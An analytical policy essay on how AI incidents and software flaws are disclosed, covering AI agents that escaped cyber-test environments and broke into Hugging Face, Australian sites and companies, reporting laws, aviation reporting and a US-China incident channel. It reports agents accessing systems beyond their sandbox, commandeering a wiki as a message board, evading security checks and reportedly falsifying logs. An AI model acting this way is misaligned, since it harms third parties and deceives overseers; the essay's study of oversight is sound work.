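The Hugging Face intrusion was the most serious. OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In Australia, the agent reached non-public files on a website that holds aggregate health statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that it saw patient records. In the worst of Anthropic's cases, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Google said its model had done no damage.

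Much of the delay came before the developers knew of the incidents. Of the 84 days in the Australian case, up to 55 passed before OpenAI logged the breach, and at least 29 afterwards. Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months. Once the company looked, it found all three incidents among 141,006 test runs in two days, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Three days later it told the victims it could reach, and three days after that it published its account.

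The other three discoveries followed from the Hugging Face case. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's public statement and cites it as the reason. Irregular, a testing contractor that both Anthropic and Google used, alerted Google in late July. OpenAI found the Australian breach while reviewing its older test runs. The three might have stayed hidden if Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion and announced it.

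The victims were unlikely to find out on their own. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at an Australian parliamentary hearing that Services Australia might never have discovered its breach without an email from OpenAI, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

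In the Hugging Face breach, part of the problem was that OpenAI did not act on what its staff had seen. In late May, an internal team noticed that models in testing were reaching the open internet when they should have been cut off. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and the staff on duty let the test continue. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. A duty to report harm to outsiders would not have applied yet, because the agents did not break into Hugging Face until two weeks after the June alert.

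### The companies' explanations

Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI had wanted to learn more before contacting anyone. He said the company had since learned that it is better to warn people even with partial information. The warning was inaccurate despite the wait. The email of 10 September said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but by the end of the month OpenAI said the model had accessed them, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

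The Australian government then lost more time. Services Australia checked the mailbox once a day and opened the email about 36 hours after it arrived. Its staff spent several days confirming the flaw and rated the incident low-impact. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident only on 19 September, nine days after the email. If Australia had needed to warn another country, those nine days would have been added to OpenAI's 84 days.

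The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that Google said its incidents did not warrant disclosure because the model had caused no damage and had stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. Google compared the incidents to a bug bounty, in which a company invites outsiders to find its security flaws and pays them for it. The comparison is weak because the three companies had not invited such testing. Google did tell those companies and the federal authorities, but the lack of publicity kept the news from other developers and foreign governments, unless somebody told them privately.

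OpenAI had a similar argument for not disclosing its "wiki incident". In spring 2026, its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI later said this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that officials knew for weeks and kept quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face affair. These accounts may both be true. OpenAI had no rule for incidents of this kind, so executives who were already handling a scandal could easily decide that this one did not need to be disclosed.

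Under a rule published on 16 September, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but it sets no fixed limit for complex ones, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Cases that affect a third party, which matter most to outsiders, also have no fixed limit, although OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Publishing too early could expose a victim that has not yet repaired its systems. That is a reason to delay publication, but the victim itself needs to know at once. In October, Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

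### What the law requires

Legal deadlines for reporting range from one hour to 15 days, but the rules differ even more in what counts as an incident.

| | Deadline | What a company must report | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models on the market | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
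| California, SB 53, since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Mainly incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Serious safety incidents, under a law that builds on California's | The state |
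| China, cybersecurity rules, since November 2025 | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Serious network security incidents, with no separate category for the behaviour of AI models | Chinese authorities |

By The Next Web's reading of the AI Act, the Hugging Face intrusion fell largely outside these rules. The duty to report begins when a developer puts a model on the market, and OpenAI says the intrusion was mainly carried out by an internal research model that it never released. A regulator might disagree with this reading, especially as GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the wiki incident, which involved a dormant site full of agents' messages, does not clearly fit any of the categories in the EU code.

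California's AI safety law covers a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls. The deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so the law does not necessarily cover OpenAI's agents evading automated security checks. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both this law and a broader bill that the governor vetoed. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that he thinks it was a mistake to settle for the narrower version.

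The Chinese rules have the shortest deadlines, but they are aimed at operators of networks that suffer incidents, so it is unclear whether a Chinese developer would have to report that its agent had broken into a foreign hospital. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, has disclosed an incident of its own, but The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that it did so months late, as Anthropic and Meta did.

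Short reporting deadlines achieve little if companies aren't looking for incidents. California's 15-day limit starts when the company discovers the incident, so if it had applied to the breach in Australia, OpenAI would have had until 27 August to report it. That is two weeks before it actually sent the email, but still 70 days after the breach. The EU's five-day limit would have moved the deadline only ten days earlier. The amendment that OpenAI proposes for California, which would require companies to monitor models during training and testing, would probably do more than a tighter deadline. But monitoring is expensive. The week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing its data for possible incidents.

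None of these laws requires the authority that receives a report to tell a foreign government. California may pass reports on to the US federal government, but whether federal officials then tell Australia or China is a political decision. As of 17 November, the United States and China had not said publicly which incidents their planned channel would cover, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

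### Telling competitors

Companies can also warn each other directly, as the Frontier Model Forum's agreement allows its six signatories to do. The agreement restricts how they may use the information, which would make it harder for an antitrust authority to portray the exchange as a cartel. However, the agreement does not require anyone to share. Those outside it include Chinese developers, xAI, the French developer Mistral and testing contractors such as Irregular.

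The Forum says its members have exchanged information about security flaws and jailbreaks. This is the easiest information for competitors to share, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, and the company that reports it can expect similar warnings in return. In Kydd's game, mutual sharing (R) is then worth more than taking a competitor's list and giving nothing (T).

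A company's own accidents are different, because a competitor can use them to win customers. In the report on its three incidents, Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing, then listed ways its own cases were less serious. All three companies in the table belong to the Forum, but neither OpenAI's first statement nor Anthropic's report mentions the agreement. The companies may have exchanged warnings privately, but Anthropic says OpenAI's public disclosure prompted its review, and Google heard from a contractor.

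### How aviation got pilots to report

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they were free to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to TWA.

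The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names before anyone else sees a report. FAA rules forbid the agency to use the reports to punish pilots, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of it from another source.

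This last protection gives pilots a reason to report, because air traffic controllers often notice their mistakes anyway. AI companies have less to gain from a similar promise, because outsiders seldom notice their mistakes and there are few rules they could break. A federal regulator's promise also would not stop victims from suing or states from investigating. Lawmakers would probably have to require companies to report first, and then protect those that report early from some of the consequences.

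The aviation system also mainly covers near misses. Airlines must still report accidents, which the legal protection does not cover. A similar scheme for AI would have suited the warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June, but it would be a poor substitute for telling Hugging Face or Services Australia that an agent had broken in.

NASA publishes many of the reports, without names, in an open database, so an airline in Beijing can learn from an American near miss without either government passing it on. AI companies could publish some near misses this way, but they would have to leave out any flaw that an attacker could still use.

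## Who is told when AI finds a software vulnerability?

Security researchers follow a routine called coordinated disclosure for flaws that attackers could still use. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately. The maker prepares a patch, an update that removes the flaw, and the finder publishes the details once users have had time to install it. The customary deadline for publishing is 90 days, or about 45 days after the patch if the maker finishes early, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The deadline presses makers to fix flaws they would rather ignore.

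Whoever hears about a flaw early has time to act before the patch is installed. Suppose a maker needs two weeks to patch a flaw in hospital software, and hospitals need another month to install the update. A government that hears about the flaw on the second day has 12 days before any hospital can get the patch and another month before they have all installed it. It can use that time to protect its own hospitals or to break into the computer systems of foreign ones.

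### Why a government might keep a flaw

Spies and police use zero-days to get into computers they could not otherwise reach. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) describes them as a strategic resource in the competition between the United States and China.

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2017, wrote in the White House's *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing* that disclosing every flaw would be "tantamount to unilateral disarmament". He argued that rivals would keep collecting flaws, and that US disclosures were unlikely to lead to fixes for the same ones because the United States could not see which flaws its rivals had found.

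But a government that keeps a flaw secret leaves its own citizens exposed. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a US National Security Agency (NSA) tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, the WannaCry attack used the tool to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals.

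### American, Chinese and European rules

The American rules cover flaws that the government knows about, while the Chinese and European rules make companies report flaws to the authorities.

| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Vulnerabilities Equities Process, with a public charter since 2017 | Rule on product vulnerabilities, 2021 | Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duty since September 2026 |
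| Who must act | Federal agencies | Makers of products | Makers of products sold in the EU |
| Which flaws | Those the government knows about and the public does not | Any in the maker's own product | Those that an attacker is already exploiting |
| Deadline | None for companies | 48 hours | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller notice |
| Who hears first | The maker, if officials decide to disclose | The industry ministry | A national cybersecurity team and the EU's cybersecurity agency |

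In the American process, officials from several agencies weigh defence, intelligence, business and foreign relations, then decide whether to tell the software's maker about a flaw. They must regularly reconsider the flaws they keep secret. The charter, the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, also allows options short of full disclosure, such as telling allies at a classified level or advising some organisations how to protect themselves without describing the flaw.

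In fiscal 2023, the US government disclosed 39 flaws through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), including 10 that it had first considered in earlier years, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The intelligence agencies do not track how many the makers patched. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* notes that the figures also omit how many flaws the government kept. Officials have previously claimed to disclose more than 90% of flaws. If that held in 2023, they kept at most about four, but outsiders cannot check. Secrecy agreements with contractors or foreign partners can also prevent officials from disclosing a flaw.

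The Chinese rule requires makers to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, read the rule as covering every company that does business in China. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the maker and the ministry. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, still list the rule among China's main cybersecurity laws.

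While the EU was debating its own law in 2023, dozens of security specialists warned in an open letter that a government collection of unpatched flaws would tempt spies and thieves. The final law lets the national team that receives a report delay sharing it with other member states for security reasons. The EU also receives reports only of flaws that at least one attacker already knows about, so its reports are less useful to a spy agency than China's.

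### Log4j and Alibaba Cloud

Log4j is a free program that records what other software does, and developers have built it into thousands of products. On 24 November 2021, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud reported a serious flaw in it to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that supports Log4j. Someone else made the flaw public before Apache released a fix, and attackers rushed to exploit it before defenders could protect their systems. One US federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks, according to the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board.

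The engineer had followed the normal practice of telling the maintainers first. The Chinese ministry heard about the flaw from a third party on 9 December, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. The ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats. Reuters' *China regulator suspends cyber security deal with Alibaba Cloud* based its account of the suspension on reports in Chinese state-backed media, since the ministry published nothing itself.

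Alibaba Cloud probably did not break the rule. The South China Morning Post's *Apache Log4j bug* explains that the rule requires companies to report flaws in their own products but only "encourages" them to report flaws in other people's. Alibaba owns the newspaper, but the company did not use this defence itself. It said that it had not realised how serious the flaw was and had failed to share the information in time. The ministry may have expected a partner to do more than the rule required.

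The American board asked the Chinese government about the sanction, but the statement it received about Log4j did not answer the question. The board worried that the penalty would discourage Chinese researchers from reporting flaws to software makers. But it found no evidence that China had known about the Log4j flaw before it became public, according to CyberScoop's *DHS Cyber Safety Review Board found no evidence China knew of Log4j*. The case suggests that the ministry wants to hear about flaws early, but it doesn't show what the ministry does with the reports.

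### Do the reports reach Chinese intelligence?

Cary and Del Rosso found that the ministry must then share the reports with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, a national computer emergency team. That team runs a database whose partners get early access to the flaws in it. One partner is the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, a Chinese intelligence service, so a company's report could reach that service.

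It is harder to establish what information passes along this route. Only Chinese citizens with a Chinese telephone number can use the industry ministry's database, and Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm who may read the reports in it. They cite a 2022 Microsoft study that found Chinese hacking groups using more zero-days and called the new rule a likely cause, but they concede that less than a year of data is too little to show a trend. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) nevertheless states as fact that the intelligence service exploits flaws submitted to the government.

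The stronger evidence concerns channels other than the 2021 rule. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that the intelligence service had probably delayed publishing serious flaws in a separate database it runs, so that hackers could use them first. Cary and Del Rosso calculate from the membership rules that 151 companies must supply this database with at least 1,955 flaws a year. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that leaked files from a Chinese hacking contractor suggest that flaws from a hacking contest went to the police ministry. This evidence does not show that intelligence officers exploit reports made under the 2021 rule, though it would be surprising if they received such reports and ignored them.

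The reports could also help Chinese defenders if security companies can read them and learn to detect an attack before a patch exists. Makers seem to get less out of the system. China's public database of flaws in industrial control systems used to add a few hundred a year, but in 2022 it added ten. Cary and Del Rosso infer that the ministry was not passing its reports on to the makers. One foreign company, whose account readers cannot check, said that it had reported its own flaws but received no reports of flaws that others had found in its products, and that it heard less from China than before.

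### One flaw, two rival governments

A company that sells in both Europe and China may now have to report the same flaw to authorities in both. If a German maker of hospital equipment discovers that criminals are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must warn a European authority within 24 hours and the Chinese ministry within 48. If nobody is exploiting the flaw yet, it has to tell only the Chinese ministry, so the Chinese government might learn of the flaw before the German government does.

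A Chinese company that sells in Europe has the opposite problem. The Chinese rule forbids giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker (Vumetric, *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, 2021). The ban is in an article of the rule about people who find and publish flaws, so it may not cover a company's report on its own product. European law also requires only a general description at first. But after Alibaba Cloud's suspension, a company may not want to rely on a lenient reading of the Chinese rule.

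Cary and Del Rosso think it would be useless for American lawmakers to demand copies of the vulnerability reports that companies send to Beijing, because the US government does not defend private networks and software makers typically patched a reported flaw within nine days in 2018–19. A central collection of reports would also attract foreign spies. They add that if early reports have so little defensive value, China may want them for purposes other than defense.

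### How long does a flaw stay secret?

A government that keeps a software flaw secret risks a rival finding it too. If the probability that a rival independently finds it is q each year, the probability that no rival has found it after n years is (1 − q)ⁿ.

In 2017 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied more than 200 zero-days and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. The same year, Herr, Schneier and Morris estimated 15 to 20% for a different set of flaws, in browsers, phones and other widely used software. Both estimates predate current AI models. The table compares RAND's figure with an assumed rate of 50% for AI-assisted discovery.

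| Years kept | Still exclusive at 5.7% a year | Still exclusive at 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 50% |
| 2 | 89% | 25% |
| 5 | 75% | 3% |
| 10 | 56% | 0.1% |

The 2026 figures from Anthropic and its partners count the flaws that one model found, not how often two searchers find the same one, but they do suggest that 50% is not absurd. Several organisations using Claude Mythos Preview told Anthropic that they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. If rivals searched ten times as fast as at the time of RAND's study and nothing else changed, they would find in one year what once took ten, or 44% of a government's secret flaws.

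Disclosing flaws to a program's maker may also shrink a rival's collection. Suppose two governments each find 100 flaws at random in the same program. If the program has 10,000 flaws, they will have about one in common, and Joyce's argument against disclosing everything fits. If it has only 200, they will have about 50 in common, so a government that told the maker about its 100 flaws would also remove about half of its rival's collection.

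A government might value a year of exclusive use of a flaw at 1, and its loss if a rival finds the flaw and uses it against the government's own citizens at 4. If q is the chance of that loss within the year, keeping the flaw is worthwhile when (1 − q) × 1 is greater than q × 4, which is when q is below 20%. With these numbers, the government would keep a flaw at RAND's rate and disclose it at 50%.

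However, AI also makes flaws easier to replace. A spy agency that can find a new flaw every week does not need each one to last for years, so it might use them quickly and never tell the maker. Legal access to other people's discoveries would also become more valuable, because a flaw reported within 48 hours can still be exploited. Faster discovery therefore weakens the case for a long-lived stockpile more than the case for secrecy.

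### Who got Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, more than 99% of the zero-days it had found were still unpatched, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). The company gave the model to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, instead of releasing it to the public. None of the named recipients was Chinese. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water and health services. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the expansion followed weeks of work with partners and the US government.

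Many European cybersecurity agencies were left out at first. Washington also ordered the company at one point to suspend all access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But Apple and Microsoft do business in China. As Cary and Del Rosso read the 2021 rule, the two companies would therefore have to tell the Chinese ministry within 48 hours about any flaw Mythos found in their products. It is unclear whether they do. If they do, Beijing may have learned of some of the model's discoveries before America's allies did.

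By 22 May the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which publish their code and often depend on volunteers. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found in them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 91% to be real and 62% to be as serious as the model had rated them.

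Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Including less serious flaws, it had reported 1,596 and they had patched 97, according to a note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Many of these flaws had most of their 90 days left, so the share patched was bound to rise. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write patches fast enough.

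If others are searching too, slowing down gives them more time to find the same flaws. At RAND's rate, a rival would find about 1.4% of unpatched flaws within 90 days, or 8 of the 530. At a rate of 50% a year, it would find about 16%, or 83. The customary 90-day deadline dates from when rediscovery was slower, but a shorter one would help only if maintainers had enough people to meet it.

Those 530 reports are almost 14 times as many as the US government disclosed through its own process in all of fiscal 2023. The two counts cover different kinds of flaws, but they suggest that private companies now make many of the decisions about whom to warn. The US process does not bind these companies, though it would presumably cover flaws that the NSA found with Mythos. The agency was using Mythos by late April, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber.

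### Objections to the restricted release

Outsiders have had trouble checking Anthropic's figures. Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions* notes that the company did not release the underlying data. Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* reports that only three of the 271 flaws Mozilla found in its Firefox browser with Mythos warranted their own entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Mozilla often groups several flaws in one entry, so the comparison is less damaging than it sounds, but it is still a good reason not to treat every reported flaw as a working attack.

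For many unpublished flaws, Anthropic offered partial proof by releasing a hash, a short string of characters computed from a document describing the flaw, according to Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm*. Nobody can work out the document from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that the text is unchanged. This proves that Anthropic had written the description by the time it released the hash, but readers need the document itself to find out whether the flaw was real. The first documents were due between July and September 2026.

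Access restrictions can also fail. According to Resilient Cyber, Bloomberg reported within weeks of the announcement that an unauthorised group had got into Mythos through a contractor. The head start was also bound to be short. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI released Astra three months after that prediction.

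These objections are good reasons to publish more data and to pay for more people to write patches. They are weaker reasons to have released the model to everyone in April, when almost none of the flaws had a patch and attackers would have had the same tool. Organisations outside the programme, including hospitals, did have to wait for others to protect them. The Los Angeles Times reported in May that the model had alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing enough that they discussed an emergency channel.

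### Flaws in the models themselves

Coordinated disclosure assumes that a single developer is responsible for a flaw and can fix it. With an AI model, several developers may be responsible, or there may be none who can do much about it.

In 2023, Zou and colleagues used openly available models to find strings of text that made those models answer dangerous requests. The same strings worked, with varying success, on closed models from OpenAI and Google. The researchers warned the companies before publishing, as coordinated disclosure requires. A company could block the published strings, but the method could generate new ones. The weakness came from how developers trained their models, and no single company could fix it for the others.

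Today, a researcher who finds a flaw that affects several companies' models has to decide whom to tell and when to publish. If one company fixes its model in a week and another needs three months, publishing after a week exposes the slower company's users. Waiting three months leaves everyone else uninformed, including developers the researcher did not think to contact.

The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can release a corrected version but cannot recall the copies that people already have. A jailbreak may work on those copies indefinitely, so publishing it after 90 days is not safe in the way that publishing a patched flaw is.

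A government that discovers a jailbreak in a rival's model is more tempted to keep it secret than it would be with an ordinary zero-day. If the model can find software flaws, the jailbreak may give the government access to many of them. But if the same jailbreak works on domestic models, criminals can use it there too, and the developers of those models need to know about it to fix it. The government could warn them quietly without telling the rival, much as the American charter allows officials to inform allies at a classified level. A patch might still reveal the jailbreak, because the rival can test the repaired model and look for what has changed.

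Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, suggests that the United States and China could discuss how to organise teams that try to make a model misbehave, without revealing the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or specialised knowledge of fields such as biology. This would improve both countries' testing without handing over a working attack, but a developer in Shanghai would still not learn that a jailbreak found in San Francisco works on its model.

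## What can the United States and China tell each other about AI?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. They had been discussing AI, with long interruptions, since 2024.

### Two delegations in Geneva

Presidents Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed that their governments should discuss the dangers of AI. Their officials did so in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Singer, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic worry and quickly turned to the export controls.

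Washington publicly called the talks "candid and constructive" and Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. But they issued no joint statement and agreed on no joint project. The foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, with the science and industry ministries in support, and diplomats responsible for the whole relationship had little reason to leave chips out of the talks. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady that relationship, whereas Washington wanted a specialised discussion of risk.

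Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Their suspicion is understandable, because a limit on both sides can keep the weaker one behind, as the missile freeze proposed in 1964 would have done to the Soviet Union.

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi did agree on one limit, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The published wording would allow an AI system to analyse radar warnings, for example, as long as a person decided whether to launch. It is therefore narrower than the Los Angeles Times's description of the agreement as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. The two governments never scheduled a second round of the Geneva talks after President Trump took office in January 2025, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting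 Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

### From Mythos to a promised channel

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 revived official interest. Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, and on 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced the dialogue by then, but Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had discussed it in interviews. Trump said it was "a little hard" to talk about guardrails while the two countries were competing. Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. Fudan University points out that this focus on non-state actors gave both governments a common threat to discuss instead of their own rivalry.

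The talks took place in the United States in September, just before Xi's visit to Washington. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led them. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as calling this the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' trade consultations. The Geneva talks therefore remain the first official AI dialogue between the two countries.

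The presidents then approved a regular dialogue and the incident channel. Each government published its own account. The table draws on Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and reporting by The Straits Times.

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
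| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Choice of words | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |

Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. If the channel covered only superintelligence as researchers use the term, it might exclude a model like Mythos. Neither government seems to intend such a limit, so the different names should do little harm if the two sides agree on what counts as an incident.

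The United States and China also disagree about what the talks should lead to. On 28 September a Chinese spokesman said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump says he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports.

### What happened in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said the two countries were still setting up the incident channel, according to the Russian state media report *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026). He also expected them to share good practices for testing models before release. A week later, EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the plans did not list this topic.

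On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips and on remote access to them. The limits on remote access affect Chinese organisations that rent computing power from data centres abroad instead of buying the chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

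Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later, during a summit of Pacific Rim leaders. Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control. Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that they would do "some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would cover or when officials would negotiate them.

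Bessent revealed another understanding in a television interview the same day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" the technology makes. He then described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. Even the broader version might let an officer approve 20 machine-chosen targets a minute.

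No written statement released after the talks included this understanding, according to VOA. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has publicly explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. In Shenzhen, the leaders did issue a written declaration with Russia, in which they reaffirmed that a nuclear war "must never be fought" and agreed to discuss reducing nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Without a text on military AI, Chinese and American officers have only Bessent's account of what their presidents promised.

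It is unclear whether the promised round of the AI dialogue took place. UDN reported that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th, apparently of November. Other outlets did not give this date, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round only as due that month. There is also no public confirmation that the incident channel is operating.

### An agent in a Chinese hospital

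The two governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report, what a notice would contain or what the recipient should do with it. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggests that Chinese negotiators know about most of these gaps. It says they ran out of time in September and wanted to take up specific questions in November, including what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report and how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if one side fails to report.

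Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent in a hacking exercise and leaves it connected to the internet by mistake. At two in the morning in Shanghai, the agent enters a hospital's network, copies patient files and locks the staff out of the system that stores test results, though nobody ordered it to.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two countries would probably focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. Under that rule, the American government would have to report this intrusion. It might not have to if the agent had only copied the files, although Chinese officials would probably find a quiet theft of data more suspicious than a breakdown. Triolo expects a broader rule, in which any break-in by an agent would trigger a notice. That would cover the quiet theft, but it could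 also produce far more notices.

The hospital needs the news most urgently, so that its staff can disconnect the affected machines and use paper records. The company has to stop the agent, preserve its logs, and then tell its own government. Washington has to reach someone in Beijing who can act at night. Bessent and He run economic policy, and neither runs a computer emergency service. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the two countries' existing AI safety institutions. If the company took 84 days to report the intrusion, as OpenAI did in Australia, Chinese investigators would probably reach their own conclusions long before the notice arrived.

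They would have reasons to suspect an attack. The traffic would come from computers rented by an American company, and spies also steal patient records. Agents may also try to hide their actions. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they reportedly falsified logs to do this. A government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident.

Suppose Chinese officials initially think an accident and an attack are equally likely. An innocent government would always say it was an accident, and a guilty one would say so 80% of the time. After hearing that claim, the officials should put the chance of an accident at 1 / (1 + 0.8), or 56%, which is only slightly higher than the original 50%.

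Now suppose the message arrives before the hospital has noticed anything, and lists the affected machines and the servers the agent used. An innocent government might manage to send such a message 60% of the time. A guilty one might do so only 5% of the time, because it would give up its own access to the network. The chance of an accident is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.05), or 92%. These figures are illustrative, and a spy agency might give up its access to one hospital to protect its access to ten others. Still, an early and useful warning is better evidence of an accident than a denial after discovery, which a guilty government could issue without giving anything up.

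Washington could send several kinds of information:

| Information | What Beijing could do with it | What it would give away |
|---|---|---|
| The time of the intrusion and the affected machines | Disconnect the right machines | Almost nothing about the model |
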